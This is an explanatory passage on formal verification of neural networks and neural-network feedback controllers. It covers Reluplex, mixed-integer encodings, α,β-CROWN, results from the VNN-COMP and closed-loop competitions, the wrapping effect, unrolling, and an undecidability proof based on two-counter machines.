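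The network was unsafe. Its typical error was only 2.4 centimeters, but for some joint angles it predicted positions more than 0.55 meters from the center. The smallest limit the program could prove was 0.575 meters, and the proof took 11 rounds and about six seconds. After Pulina and Tacchella retrained the network with the false alarms as extra examples, the program could prove a limit of 0.45 meters.

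Even with three units, greater precision took the solver much longer. With p = 0.5, it needed 0.13 seconds to prove a generous limit of 0.65 meters. With p = 0.05 it needed 30 seconds, and with p = 0.005 about 27 hours. The time grew because a smooth curve was divided into more pieces, each of which is another case for the solver to consider. Depth was not a factor, since the network had only one hidden layer.

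### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

According to Katz and colleagues, the specialized tools before theirs could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Their program, Reluplex, verified properties of the ACAS Xu networks, each with five inputs, six hidden layers and 300 ReLUs in total.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. It represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, which may be inconsistent at first. The program searches for values that satisfy all the linear conditions, then repairs one inconsistent ReLU at a time. Each repair may break other conditions, which the program must repair later. It splits a ReLU into an active and an inactive case only after repairing it five times. It also keeps tightening the variables' bounds, which settles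 more ReLUs. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs settled all the others.

The Reluplex paper tested ten properties. One requires the network's score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a certain threshold (a low score marks a good choice) when an intruder is far away and much slower than the aircraft. Reluplex proved this for 41 of the 45 networks in about 110 hours, or 2.7 hours per network, and ran out of time on the other four. It used about 37,000 splits per network, a tiny fraction of the 2^300 possible combinations. Two properties about an intruder straight ahead took about 11 and 5 minutes per network. For another property, Reluplex found a counterexample after 11 hours. This confirmed an inconsistency between one network and the original table that simulations had also shown.

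These networks were at least ten times as large as any that earlier methods had verified. But the proofs weren't completely rigorous, because Reluplex calculated with rounded numbers. The program monitored the rounding error and corrected it when it grew too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct result.

### ReLUs as yes-or-no variables

Engineers can also give the problem to a general-purpose optimizer that accepts variables restricted to whole numbers. Sälzer and Lange write out the encoding. For a ReLU with input z and output y, it adds a variable s for the amount by which z falls below zero, and a variable q that must be 0 or 1:

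z = y − s, with y ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0

y ≤ M⁺(1 − q) and s ≤ M⁻q

M⁺ and M⁻ are constants chosen so that z is always between −M⁻ and M⁺. If q is 0, s must be 0 and y equals z, so the unit is active. If q is 1, y must be 0 and the unit is inactive. All the conditions are linear, so the network can be written as a mixed-integer linear program.

The optimizer usually begins by letting q take any value between 0 and 1, then splits the problem into q = 0 and q = 1 where necessary. While q is free, the largest possible y lies on the same upper line as in linear bound propagation, with M⁺ as u and −M⁻ as l. If z is between −1 and 1 and both constants are 1, y can be at most 0.5 at z = 0. If both constants are 100 instead, y can be as high as 50 at the same point. Mixed-integer encodings therefore need tight limits for every unit, and those are harder to get in the later layers of a deep network.

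In 2017, Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with the commercial optimizer Gurobi on eight simple questions about two ACAS Xu networks. Gurobi answered three in about a second each but didn't finish the other five within four hours. According to its logs, it was fast when it needed no splits and ran out of time whenever it needed them. Reluplex answered all eight in 2 to 93 seconds each. Current verifiers still use mixed-integer encodings for smaller networks. Li and colleagues consider these encodings suitable only for relatively shallow networks with piecewise linear units, in part because they make little use of graphics processors.

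### Linear bounds with branch and bound

The verifier α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It usually starts by searching for a counterexample, following the gradient from many inputs in the box towards a violation. If this finds nothing, it computes linear bounds once for the whole box. If these don't settle the question, it splits the problem, computes new bounds for each part, drops the parts that the bounds settle and splits the rest again. A graphics processor can compute bounds for tens of thousands of parts at once.

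The α in its name stands for the slopes of the lower lines, which the program adjusts by gradient ascent to tighten the bounds. The β stands for multipliers that account for splits on undecided units. Suppose one part of the problem assumes s ≥ 0, where s is the input to some unit, and the program needs a lower limit for a quantity F. For any β ≥ 0, F is at least F − βs when s ≥ 0, so the smallest value of F − βs over the whole box is a valid lower limit for F in this part. The program adjusts β to make this limit as high as possible.

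The example with five pairs of layers has 20 undecided ReLUs and therefore about a million combinations of signs, but two good splits reduce these to four cases. The verifier first splits on the sign of s = a + b in the first pair. If s ≥ 0, the first pair passes s on exactly, so the second pair also receives a + b. Over the whole box a + b can be as low as −2, but with β = 1 the expression F − βs becomes (a + b) − (a + b) = 0, so the lower limit rises to zero. This settles the two ReLUs for s in the second pair, and the same argument works for all the later pairs. Splitting on the sign of a − b in the same way settles the remaining ReLUs, and the upper limit falls from 1.97 to the true value of 1.

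The five pairs side by side also have 20 undecided ReLUs. Their linear bounds are tighter, at 1.5 for each output, but the signs in one pair don't constrain the signs in another. A property that involves all five outputs, such as a limit on their sum, may therefore require up to 4^5 = 1,024 cases. In this example the deep network has looser bounds but far fewer cases, so depth and the number of undecided units don't always have the same effect.

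A verifier can also split the inputs instead of the units. Li and colleagues describe a rule that multiplies each input's range by its coefficient in the linear bound and halves the range of the input with the largest product, because that input affects the bound most. Smaller input ranges tighten the linear bounds on each ReLU, so the verifier can show that more units are always active or always inactive. This works well when there are few inputs. Halving the range of each of the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network gives 32 regions to check, while doing the same for the 3,072 values in a small color image would give 2^3072. PyRAT, another verifier, therefore splits inputs for small problems and ReLUs for large networks.

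### Results of the verification competitions

The yearly competition VNN-COMP tests these tools on the same problems. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) write that the best tools seem to be converging on linear bounds combined with branch and bound, run on graphics processors. α,β-CROWN won that year, settling 2,575 problems in the main track with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. NeuralSAT settled 2,437 and PyRAT 2,092. When the organizers allowed for tiny rounding differences in the counterexamples, α,β-CROWN had the highest score on each of the 16 sets of problems in the main track. Scores are relative to the other tools, so the highest score on a set doesn't mean that α,β-CROWN solved every problem in it.

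Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report a larger contest, with 13 tools and 3,373 problems in the main track. α,β-CROWN came first again, followed by Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code. PyRAT was third and NeuralSAT fourth. The time limits totaled about 132 hours, an average of a little over two minutes per problem. The problems still include ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks, some of which originally took days to verify. The 2025 rules allowed 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu problem.

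SuperSimple, one of the 2026 entries, was a test of how far a tool can get without branch and bound. It searches for a counterexample and then computes linear bounds once, with and without adjusting the slopes. It came ninth, ahead of four other tools, partly because it attempted every set of problems while those four skipped some. Still, its result showed that a simple method can compete.

The tools also make mistakes. In the competition, a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. The organizers include some problems with hidden counterexamples, so a tool that reports a proof for one of them probably has a bug. In 2025, they found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another, because the two computers rounded numbers differently. Many verifiers prove properties of the network in exact arithmetic, but the program that runs the network rounds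 its numbers. When an output is close to the limit set by a property, rounding can change whether the property holds.

### Separating depth from other causes

The networks in the competition differ in many ways besides depth, so the rankings can't isolate its effect. The number of parameters is also a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, because the problems differ in how much the inputs can vary. Some problems for the largest network, the image classifier VGGNet-16 with 138 million parameters, let only a single pixel vary, while some for an ACAS Xu network, with about 13,000 parameters, let all five inputs vary over large ranges.

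The effect of the input range is clearest when the network stays the same. Katz and colleagues checked whether an ACAS Xu network with six hidden layers gives the same advice when its inputs change slightly. Around one point, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove this for changes of up to 0.01 in each input, 221 seconds for up to 0.025, and about four hours for up to 0.1. Larger ranges probably took longer because they can leave more ReLUs undecided.

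A set of problems called Relusplitter tests the effect of undecided units more directly. It takes an existing network and produces another that computes the same function but has more undecided units. For example, suppose that the input z of a ReLU is always between 1 and 3, so the unit simply passes z on. We can replace it with two units that compute

ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2

This also equals z, but both new units are undecided. The depth is unchanged, yet the property is harder to verify, and the organizers allow three times as much time for the new networks.

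Width can make a shallow network hard to verify too. The SAT ReLU problems are random 3-SAT formulas translated into networks with one hidden layer, much as in the proof of NP-hardness. The networks have up to 100 inputs and 700 hidden units. The problems' designer knows in advance which formulas have a solution, so they also reveal verifiers that give wrong answers.

The kind of operation also affects how hard a network is to check. A vision transformer compares parts of an image by multiplying signals together, so its nonlinear steps are more complicated than a ReLU. The α,β-CROWN team used only two or three layers in its transformer problems because such networks are difficult to verify. Its ReLU networks for the CIFAR-100 image collection are much deeper, with 17 or 19 convolutional layers and two linear ones.

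The way a network is trained can offset some of the difficulty that depth adds. The CORA problems test this with a single design, seven layers of 250 ReLUs, trained on three image collections in three ways. One is ordinary training, and the other two aim to make verification easier. Each problem has a time limit of about 30 seconds, which favors networks with tighter bounds. The CIFAR-100 networks were trained using linear bounds like those the verifier computes. For some images, computing these bounds once is enough to verify the network despite its roughly 20 layers. The α,β-CROWN team removed those images from the competition because they were too easy.

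## Why does feeding the output back make verification harder still?

The verifiers described so far bound a single pass through a network. In a closed loop, each command changes the next state the network receives, and a bound that is exact for one pass can become useless after a few passes. This happens even with the two-unit controller from the first section.

### Bounds on a two-unit controller

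The controller u = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals −x, so it turns the plant x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k) into the closed loop x(k+1) = 0.2x(k). If the state starts between −1 and 1, the next state is between −0.2 and 0.2. A verifier has to find this range from bounds on the two ReLU units.

The simplest method bounds the controller and the plant separately. Each ReLU outputs a number between 0 and 1, so the command is between −1 and 1. The plant's own term, 1.2x, is between −1.2 and 1.2. Their sum is between −2.2 and 2.2, a range eleven times as wide as the true one. Each later step multiplies the range by 2.2 again. After five steps the limits are about −51.5 and 51.5, while the true state is within 0.00032 of zero.

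The bounds on the network are tight, because the command takes every value from −1 to 1. The loss of precision comes from ignoring how u depends on x. Reaching 2.2 would require x = 1 and u = 1 at the same moment, but the controller gives u = 1 only when x = −1.

Linear bounds keep part of this link. With a slope of 1/2 for the lower lines, the two units satisfy

x/2 ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ x/2 + 1/2

−x/2 ≤ ReLU(−x) ≤ −x/2 + 1/2

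The command is therefore between −x − 1/2 and −x + 1/2. Adding 1.2x gives a next state of 0.2x plus or minus 0.5, which is between −0.7 and 0.7. This is still 3.5 times the true range, but it lies inside the starting range, so one step is enough to prove that the state stays between −1 and 1 forever.

The best slope depends on the plant. For the network alone, a slope of 0 is best, since it gives the exact limits of −1 and 1 for the command. In the loop it is the worst choice, because the limits for the state then grow by a fifth at every step. A slope of 0.7 works best:

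| Method | Limits after one step | Limits after five steps |
|---|---|---|
| True range | ±0.2 | ±0.00032 |
| Separate intervals | ±2.2 | ±51.5 |
| Linear bounds, slope 0 | ±1.2 | ±2.5 |
| Linear bounds, slope 1/2 | ±0.7 | ±0.17 |
| Linear bounds, slope 0.7 | ±0.5 | ±0.03 |

Splitting the starting range at x = 0 removes the error because it settles both units. With separate intervals, splitting helps much less. Even 20 pieces of width 0.1 leave limits of −0.3 and 0.3 after one step, and for a plant with four state variables, dividing each variable's range into 20 would produce 160,000 pieces.

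### A controller treated as an opponent

A method that uses only the range of the commands has to allow for the worst command in that range at every moment. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, compare this to treating the controller as an adversary. They illustrate it with a plant that moves continuously:

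x1' = −2x1 + x2

x2' = x1 − 2x2 + u

This plant is stable without any control, and the controller u = −3x1 − 3x2 makes it settle faster. The task is to find a box around the origin, from −a to a in x1 and from −b to b in x2, that no trajectory leaves.

No such box exists if we use only the range of the commands. At the middle of the top edge, where x1 = 0 and x2 = b, the controller's command is −3b, which pushes the state back into the box. But the command at the middle of the bottom edge is 3b, so the range for the whole box includes 3b. With that command, x2' at the top edge would be −2b + 3b = b, and the state would leave the box.

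Jafarpour and colleagues then bound the command separately on each edge, which proves that trajectories stay inside every box with a/b between 0.5 and 1.25. Substituting the controller's formula into the plant's equations raises the upper limit to 2.5. This controller is a weighted sum with no hidden layer, so the difficulty can't come from depth.

### Errors that carry over to the next step

Most closed-loop tools compute a set that contains every state the system can reach in one step, then start the next step from that set. Rober and How (2024) describe this as taking over-approximations of over-approximations in *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops*. Any unreachable state included in the set at one step produces more unreachable states at the next.

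Such states can enter even if the bounds on every state variable are exact, because a box is often the wrong shape. Suppose each step of a closed loop turns the state by 45 degrees around the origin and brings it 10% closer. The starting states fill a square that extends from −1 to 1 in both state variables. After one step, they fill a tilted square with its corners on the axes, 1.27 from the origin. The smallest upright box around it extends from −1.27 to 1.27 in both variables and has twice the area of the tilted square. The analysis then applies the next step to this whole box, including the four corners that the loop can't reach.

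After eight steps, the true square is upright again and extends from −0.43 to 0.43, while the box extends from −6.9 to 6.9. The boxes grow without limit even though the loop is stable. This growth is called the wrapping effect. Interval arithmetic lost accuracy in the same way across the layers of the network that computed a + b and a − b.

Tilted shapes reduce the effect but take more computation. CLIPPER, Akinwande and colleagues' verifier, returns each reachable set as an upright box, while CORA uses zonotopes, which can have slanted sides. Akinwande and colleagues think this is probably why CORA did better on problems in which a vehicle turns.

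A nonlinear plant needs its own bounds. The position of a wheeled robot, for example, depends on the sine and cosine of its heading. One can replace the sine of an angle with the angle itself, in radians, and add a margin for the error. The margin is 0.024 for angles of up to 30 degrees either way and 0.57 for angles of up to 90 degrees, so tripling the range makes the margin about 24 times as large. A loose set therefore loosens the bounds on both the plant and the network, and both errors enter the next set.

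In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) describe an extreme case. Their plant is an aircraft that uses camera images to steer along a taxiway, and its heading changes with the tangent of the steering angle. They added the plant's equations to the network as a final layer and ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on the combined network. The tangent goes to infinity at 90 degrees, and the verifier's initial bounds on the steering angle were loose enough to allow infinite outputs, so the verification failed. They then switched to a method that approximates the plant with a linear formula around each set and adds the formula's largest possible error.

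### Several steps as one network

Unrolling treats several steps as one large network, so a verifier can avoid computing a set at every step. Nguyen and Widrow pictured their truck's run in the same way to train its controller. In the turning-square example, two steps turn the state by 90 degrees, which leaves the square upright. Bounding both steps at once therefore gives the exact limits, −0.81 and 0.81.

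*Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) called the build-up of error over many steps an open challenge and suggested computing the reachable set several steps ahead at once. Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab proved in *One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems* (2022) that this approach reduces the compounding of errors.

The taxiing aircraft shows how much each remedy contributes. Its state is its distance from the center line and its heading error. Nobody can list all the images that a camera might produce, so Cai and colleagues replaced the camera with a second network, which generates an image from the state and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. They divided the state space into 128 by 128 cells and repeatedly computed which cells the aircraft could reach from a wide range of starting states, until the set of cells stopped changing.

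An earlier method bounded the steering command and the plant separately, and its final set had 661 cells. When Cai and colleagues kept the link between state and command, the set shrank to 383 cells. Unrolling two steps at a time reduced it to 240. All three cases used the same network, so nearly two-thirds of the cells in the first set came only from how the method handled the loop.

Unrolling takes a lot of time and memory because the depth of the combined network is the number of steps times the number of layers in the controller. Rober and How tested unrolling on a wheeled robot that has to avoid two obstacles for 52 steps. The controller has three hidden layers, with 40, 20 and 10 ReLUs. Unrolled over the whole run, it has 156 hidden layers and 3,640 ReLUs. The time to compute linear bounds grows roughly with the square of the depth, so bounding the whole run at once takes about 2,700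 times as long as bounding one step, whereas going step by step takes 52 times as long. The unrolled calculation ran out of memory before it finished, on a computer with 32 gigabytes.

Dividing the starting states into 648 pieces and following each one step by step proved the robot safe, but it took nine minutes and used all the memory. Rober and How's own method took about nine seconds. It computes boxes step by step. A loose box is a problem only if it touches an obstacle, so when one does, the method recomputes it by unrolling from an earlier step. A method that unrolled on a fixed schedule took about as long but failed to prove safety.

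*TTT* (2024) presents another way to unroll only where it helps, using a procedure that chooses when to unroll within a given computing budget. It produced reachable sets 20 to 70% faster than earlier hand-tuned schedules, with the same error. Zhang and Xu (2026) avoid unrolling altogether in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*. Their method works with pairs of states, one before and one after a step, and can compute the reachable sets exactly. To limit computation, it can treat only a fixed number of undecided ReLUs exactly and use looser bounds for the rest.

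Feedback can also make splitting more effective. Over five steps, the two-unit controller has ten undecided ReLUs and therefore 1,024 combinations of signs. But its state never changes sign, so a single split at the start decides all ten. In an unrolled loop, the verifier can also split the states in the middle of a run, which it can't do with a single network. When Akinwande and colleagues allowed such splits on two problems, the final sets had 1.4 to 1.7 times less volume than with the same number of splits at the start only.

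### Why frequent updates weaken the proof

Control engineers usually prefer a controller that updates its command more often, because it can respond sooner to disturbances. But with more frequent updates, a verifier must analyze more steps to cover the same amount of time, and each step can add error.

ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, measured the effect on the taxiing aircraft. They kept the controller the same, changed how often it acted, and counted the cells from which they could guarantee that the aircraft would stay on the runway:

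| Updates per second | Cells with a guarantee |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 0% |

At 100 updates per second, a 20-second run has 2,000 steps. The aircraft moves at most five centimeters per step, and a cell is about 17 centimeters wide. But if any state in a cell can cross into the next cell, the method has to count the whole next cell as reachable, so the reachable set can grow by a cell at every step.

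Cai and colleagues found an example of this with a car that has to brake behind a stopped vehicle. Each of their cells covered 0.6 meters of distance and 0.3 meters per second of speed, and the controller acted 20 times per second. Analyzing one step at a time, they couldn't prove a single cell safe, even the one where the car is 60 meters away and almost at rest. A car in that cell moves at most 1.5 centimeters per step, but the reachable set advances by a whole cell, as if the car were traveling at 12 meters per second.

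Unrolling three steps at a time proved 2,669 of the 10,000 cells safe. Simulations had found crashes from 3,463 cells, and the remaining 38.7% stayed undecided. Analyzing more than three steps at once took too long. Cai and colleagues then made the controller act less often, which left only 7.4% of the cells undecided at ten updates per second and 3.5% at five. The car braked slightly worse, with simulated crashes from 1.7% more cells at ten updates per second and 4.4% more at five.

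They also tried a second braking controller with a deeper network. Together with its image generator, the first controller had 8 convolutional layers, while the second had 22 and two attention layers, the kind that transformers use. With three steps unrolled, the deeper version left 7.8% of the cells undecided, compared with 38.7% for the shallower one. The two controllers brake differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth, but it does show that a loop with a much deeper network can be easier to verify.

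To get around the problem of frequent updates, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues also tried replacing the network within each cell with a linear formula plus a margin for its error. A tool for differential equations can then follow the aircraft as if the controller acted continuously, so the number of updates no longer determines the number of steps in the analysis. This method guaranteed safety for 84% of the cells, more than were guaranteed safe at ten updates per second.

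The 84% is proven only if the margins are wide enough. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues checked the margins with two open-loop verifiers, but got no answer for about 80% of the cells, even with a 12-hour time limit for one of the verifiers. In a few of the cells that the verifiers did settle, the network's outputs were about 5% outside the allowed range. Widening the margins by 10% lowered the share of safe cells only to 83%, but most of the margins remained unconfirmed.

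### A loop that runs a computer program

These methods either cover a limited number of steps or look for a set of states that the loop never leaves. Schilling and Zimmermann proved that no algorithm can determine, for every neural-network control system, whether the system can ever reach a bad state, even for the simplest plants.

Their proof uses the two-counter machine, a very simple computer. Its program is a numbered list of instructions, and its memory consists of two counters that hold whole numbers from zero up. There are four kinds of instruction:

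- Add 1 to a counter.
- Subtract 1 from a counter, or leave it at zero.
- Jump to a given line if a counter is zero, and otherwise go on to the next line.
- Stop.

Marvin Minsky proved in the 1960s that no algorithm can decide, for every program of a certain kind, whether it ever stops. Schilling and Zimmermann turn each of these programs into a closed loop that reaches a particular set of states exactly when the program stops.

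The loop's state consists of three numbers: the current line p and the counters c and d. The network computes their values after one instruction. The plant takes the network's output as its new state, so P(x, u) = u. Each control step therefore carries out one instruction, and feeding the output back runs the program.

The network first has to detect which line is current. For line number n, it computes

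h = ReLU(p − n + 1)

a = ReLU(h − 2ReLU(h − 1))

For whole numbers, a is 1 if p equals n and 0 otherwise. For example, with n = 3, p = 2 gives h = 0 and a = 0, p = 3 gives h = 1 and a = 1, and p = 4 gives h = 2 and a = ReLU(2 − 2) = 0.

Each line of the program then has its own block of units, which changes the state only if a is 1. In a slightly simplified form, the blocks for the counter c compute the following:

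- To add 1, the block replaces c with c + a and p with p + a.
- To subtract 1, it replaces c with ReLU(c − a) and p with p + a.
- To jump to line m if c is zero, it computes z = ReLU(a − c), which is 1 only if the line is current and c is zero. It then replaces p with p + a + (m − n − 1)z, which equals m if z is 1.

All the blocks run in parallel. In a program with ten instructions before the stop, one block outputs the new state and the other nine output the old one. The last layer adds the ten outputs and subtracts the old state nine times, which leaves the new state. At the stop instruction, no block is active, so the state no longer changes.

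Suppose line 0 of a program adds 1 to c, line 1 jumps back to line 0 if d is zero, and line 2 stops the program. The loop's state, written as (line, c, d), starts at (0, 0, 0), then moves to (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 2, 0) and so on. Since d is always zero, the program never reaches line 2. This is easy to see here, but no algorithm can determine whether any given loop reaches the stop. Such an algorithm could also determine whether any given program stops, which Minsky proved impossible.

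The network in this proof has three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and whole-number weights. The loop starts from a single known state, and its trajectory can be computed exactly. None of the causes discussed so far, such as loose bounds, wrapping or a nonlinear plant, contributes to the difficulty. Researchers already knew that the problem is undecidable for some complicated plants, even without a controller. Schilling and Zimmermann's theorem shows that with a neural-network controller, it is undecidable even for a trivial plant.

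### One hidden layer is enough here too

The theorem doesn't depend on the six hidden layers either. Schilling and Zimmermann convert the network into one with a single wide hidden layer by placing the original layers side by side. At each control step, every layer processes the numbers that the layer before it produced at the previous step. The plant's state holds these numbers between steps. The original network has seven layers including the output layer, so the new loop takes seven steps to carry out one instruction.

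The intermediate numbers could be mistaken for a finished program. To prevent this, the state includes seven more numbers, one of them 1 and the rest 0. The 1 moves one place at each step, and the target set includes only states in which it is back in its starting place.

In this construction, repetition can replace depth, because the loop passes the numbers through a shallow network as many times as necessary. Verifying shallow controllers over unlimited time is therefore undecidable too. The shallow version needs a larger state, which grows with the length of the program, while the version with six hidden layers always needs only three numbers.

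### What remains decidable

Schilling and Zimmermann also proved that for many plants the problem is semi-decidable, meaning that some algorithm will always detect when the loop can reach the target set but may run forever when it can't. From a single starting state, the algorithm can simulate the loop and check each state, but with infinitely many starting states it has to compute with whole sets. A ReLU network turns a set with flat sides into a finite number of such sets. If the plant does the same, the algorithm can compute the exact reachable set after each step and check whether it overlaps the target.

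The theorem covers a broader class of plants, those that a finite automaton can describe by reading the binary digits of the state, the command and the next state. These include plants that switch between several linear rules, such as some models of adaptive cruise control. If the target is a set of bad states, the algorithm will eventually find any fault in the loop, but it may never confirm that a safe loop is safe.

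An undecidable problem can still have many easy cases, because undecidability only rules out a method that works for every case. For the two-unit controller, a single step of linear bounds proved that the state stays between −1 and 1 forever, and the taxiing aircraft's reachable set stopped changing after less than half a minute of simulated time. The theorem also assumes counters that can grow without limit, while a real controller stores its numbers in a fixed amount of memory. A verifier could in principle try every combination of values, but three 32-bit numbers have about 8 × 10^28 combinations.

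For a limited number of steps, the question is decidable if the plant is linear, because the unrolled loop is then a single ReLU network. Answering it is still NP-hard in general, and here the controller's depth does affect how much computation this takes. Over 50 steps, a controller with one hidden layer unrolls into 50 hidden layers, and one with six unrolls into 300. Doubling the controller's hidden layers, or updating the command twice as often over the same period, doubles these numbers.

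## How large a controller can be verified now?

Time, memory and loose bounds limit the size of the controllers that tools can verify. In 2026, tools proved properties of plants with up to 12 state variables and of controllers with up to 1,000 hidden units, mostly over 10 to 50 control steps.

### Two families of tools

Akinwande and colleagues divide closed-loop verifiers into propagative and combinatorial tools. Propagative tools push a reachable set forward one step at a time. Combinatorial tools encode the plant and the network, often for several steps at once, as a single search problem.

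CORA, POLAR, JuliaReach, NNV, CROWN-Reach and immrax are propagative. Several of them describe the plant's motion with Taylor models. A Taylor model expresses a state variable as a polynomial in the starting state plus an error interval, for example 0.5 + 0.2a − 0.1a² ± 0.01, where a is a starting coordinate. The polynomials show how each variable depends on the starting state, and therefore how the variables depend on each other. The interval only bounds the size of the error, so it doesn't preserve how that error depends on the starting state or other variables.

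CORA and POLAR each propagate one kind of set through both the network and the plant. This preserves more of the link between state and command, but limits the network analysis to operations those sets allow. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach use Taylor models for the plant and a different method for the network, which is linear bound propagation in CROWN-Reach and zonotopes in JuliaReach. Both can use a fast method for each half of the loop, but they lose information when they convert between the two representations.

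OVERT and its successor OvertPoly are combinatorial tools that enclose each nonlinear term of the plant, such as the sine of an angle, between two surfaces made of flat pieces. Choosing a piece requires yes-or-no variables, as does each undecided ReLU, so the whole loop becomes a mixed-integer linear program. The program keeps every link between state and command, but solving it takes a lot of computing time, because a 50-step run of a controller with 500 ReLUs can need 25,000 yes-or-no variables for the controller alone. These tools also can't handle sigmoid or tanh controllers, whose curves have no flat pieces.

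### Results of the 2026 competition

CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and immrax took part in the 2026 competition that Sasaki and colleagues report. This table gives the times of three of these tools on ten problems. A time with no note beside it means that the tool proved the property, and 3 × 100 means three hidden layers of 100 units each.

| Problem | State variables | Hidden units | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
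|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Cart with rotating weight, stay in a box | 4 | 3 × 100 | 9.0 s | 2.9 s | 66 s |
| Car model, reach a goal | 4 | 1 × 500 | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 2 × 25 | 4.1 s | 0.6 s | 4.1 s |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | 3 × 64 | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
| Robot navigation, standard controller | 4 | 2 × 64 | 412 s | 135 s | undecided |
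| Robot navigation, robust controller | 4 | 2 × 64 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 33 s | 3,466 s | undecided |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | undecided | no result | undecided |
| Airplane | 12 | 100, 100, 20 | violation, 6.8 s | violation, 6.1 s | violation, 1.9 s |

A deeper controller doesn't necessarily take longer to verify. Cruise control has the deepest network in the table, and all three tools finished it in a few seconds. The two navigation controllers have the same layers and plant, yet CORA took about 180 times as long on one as on the other. They differ in their training, which the next section discusses.

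The quadrotor was hard to verify because of its plant, whose 12 state variables interact through sines, cosines and products. Six of them can start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. CROWN-Reach divided the set of starting states into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach could prove the property only when each of the six starting ranges was a hundredth as wide, which shrank the set to a trillionth of its volume.

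In the docking problem, the plant is linear, but the spacecraft's speed must stay below 0.2 meters per second plus a small multiple of its distance from the target. At the closest and fastest starting state, the speed is about 0.396 and the limit is about 0.403, so even a slight over-approximation crosses the limit. CORA's reachable set grew out of control although its simulations looked stable, and JuliaReach succeeded only after halving the range of starting velocities. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the specification, the only nonlinear one in the competition.

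Another problem, balancing a pole on a cart, was hard because the controller updates so frequently. It acts every 0.02 seconds and the specification covers ten seconds, which makes 500 steps. Only CORA proved the property, in 227 seconds. It did so after shrinking each starting range to 40% of its width, which left less than 3% of the original volume.

The tools also found real faults. The double pendulum with the controller labeled "more robust" violated its specification, as did the airplane. In the aircraft collision-avoidance problem VerticalCAS, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved safety for the slowest of four initial descent rates and found collisions for the two fastest. For the remaining rate, the result depended on how hard the pilot accelerates after an advisory. The specification covers every allowed acceleration, but the tools checked only two fixed ways of choosing it, so even their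 safety proofs don't establish the full specification.

Sasaki and colleagues call the networks in the competition fairly simple. None has more than a thousand units, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. The same 12 problems had appeared in 2025, and the list of solved ones barely changed in a year. JuliaReach did become faster, and its proof for the other double-pendulum controller took 14 minutes instead of 40.

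### The same controller in three different loops

The fourth tool, immrax, proved the cruise-control property in 0.12 seconds, faster than any of the others. But it analyzes a slightly different system, in which the network updates its command continuously instead of holding each command until the next update.

How often the controller updates can change the verification result. The single pendulum's angle must stay between 0 and 1 radian from half a second after the start. The other three tools proved that it does when the controller issues a new command every 0.05 seconds, but with continuous updates, immrax found a starting state from which the pendulum reaches that range too late.

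Akinwande and colleagues used a third version for their own tests, replacing each plant's continuous motion with straight-line steps. In each step, the state changes at a constant rate until the next update. The pendulum breaks its specification in this version too. The cart with a rotating weight also breaks its goal-reaching specification, although all four tools in the competition had proved that property for the continuous plant. The simplified cart swings much too far because a frictionless spring that moves in straight-line steps of half a second gains about 12% in amplitude at every step.

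These results do not contradict each other, because each concerns a different closed loop. An engineer still has to decide which loop matches the machine, and here the choice of time step mattered more than any property of the network.

### Plant and controller in one graph

In a September 2026 study, Akinwande and colleagues try to combine the strengths of both families. Their verifier, CLIPPER, puts the plant and the controller into one graph, repeats it for each time step, and runs linear bound propagation with branch and bound over the whole graph.

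Existing tools have linear bounds for activation functions, but a plant may also contain terms like speed times the cosine of the heading. To bound each such term, CLIPPER first places a grid over its inputs and encloses the term between two surfaces made of flat pieces, as OvertPoly does. It then places one flat surface below all the grid points of the lower surface and another above all those of the upper surface. The tilt of these flat surfaces is adjustable, so gradient steps can tighten the bounds.

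Splitting the input range can tighten the bounds on a function, such as x² between −1 and 1. With grid points at −1, 0 and 1, the upper enclosure has heights 1, 0 and 1. The lower one has heights 0.75, −0.25 and 0.75, because its straight segments must stay below the curve. Without a split, horizontal lines at −0.25 and 1 contain both enclosures, with a gap of 1.25. If CLIPPER splits the range at 0, the lines x − 0.25 and x enclose the right half, with a gap of 0.25.

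At each stage of the search, CLIPPER can split either a state variable at some time step or a unit in the network. It uses gradients to estimate which split would most improve the final bound. In the competition problems it always split a state because, according to Akinwande and colleagues, most of the error that mattered came from the plant. In the car model, only 7 of the controller's 500 units were undecided during the first pass.

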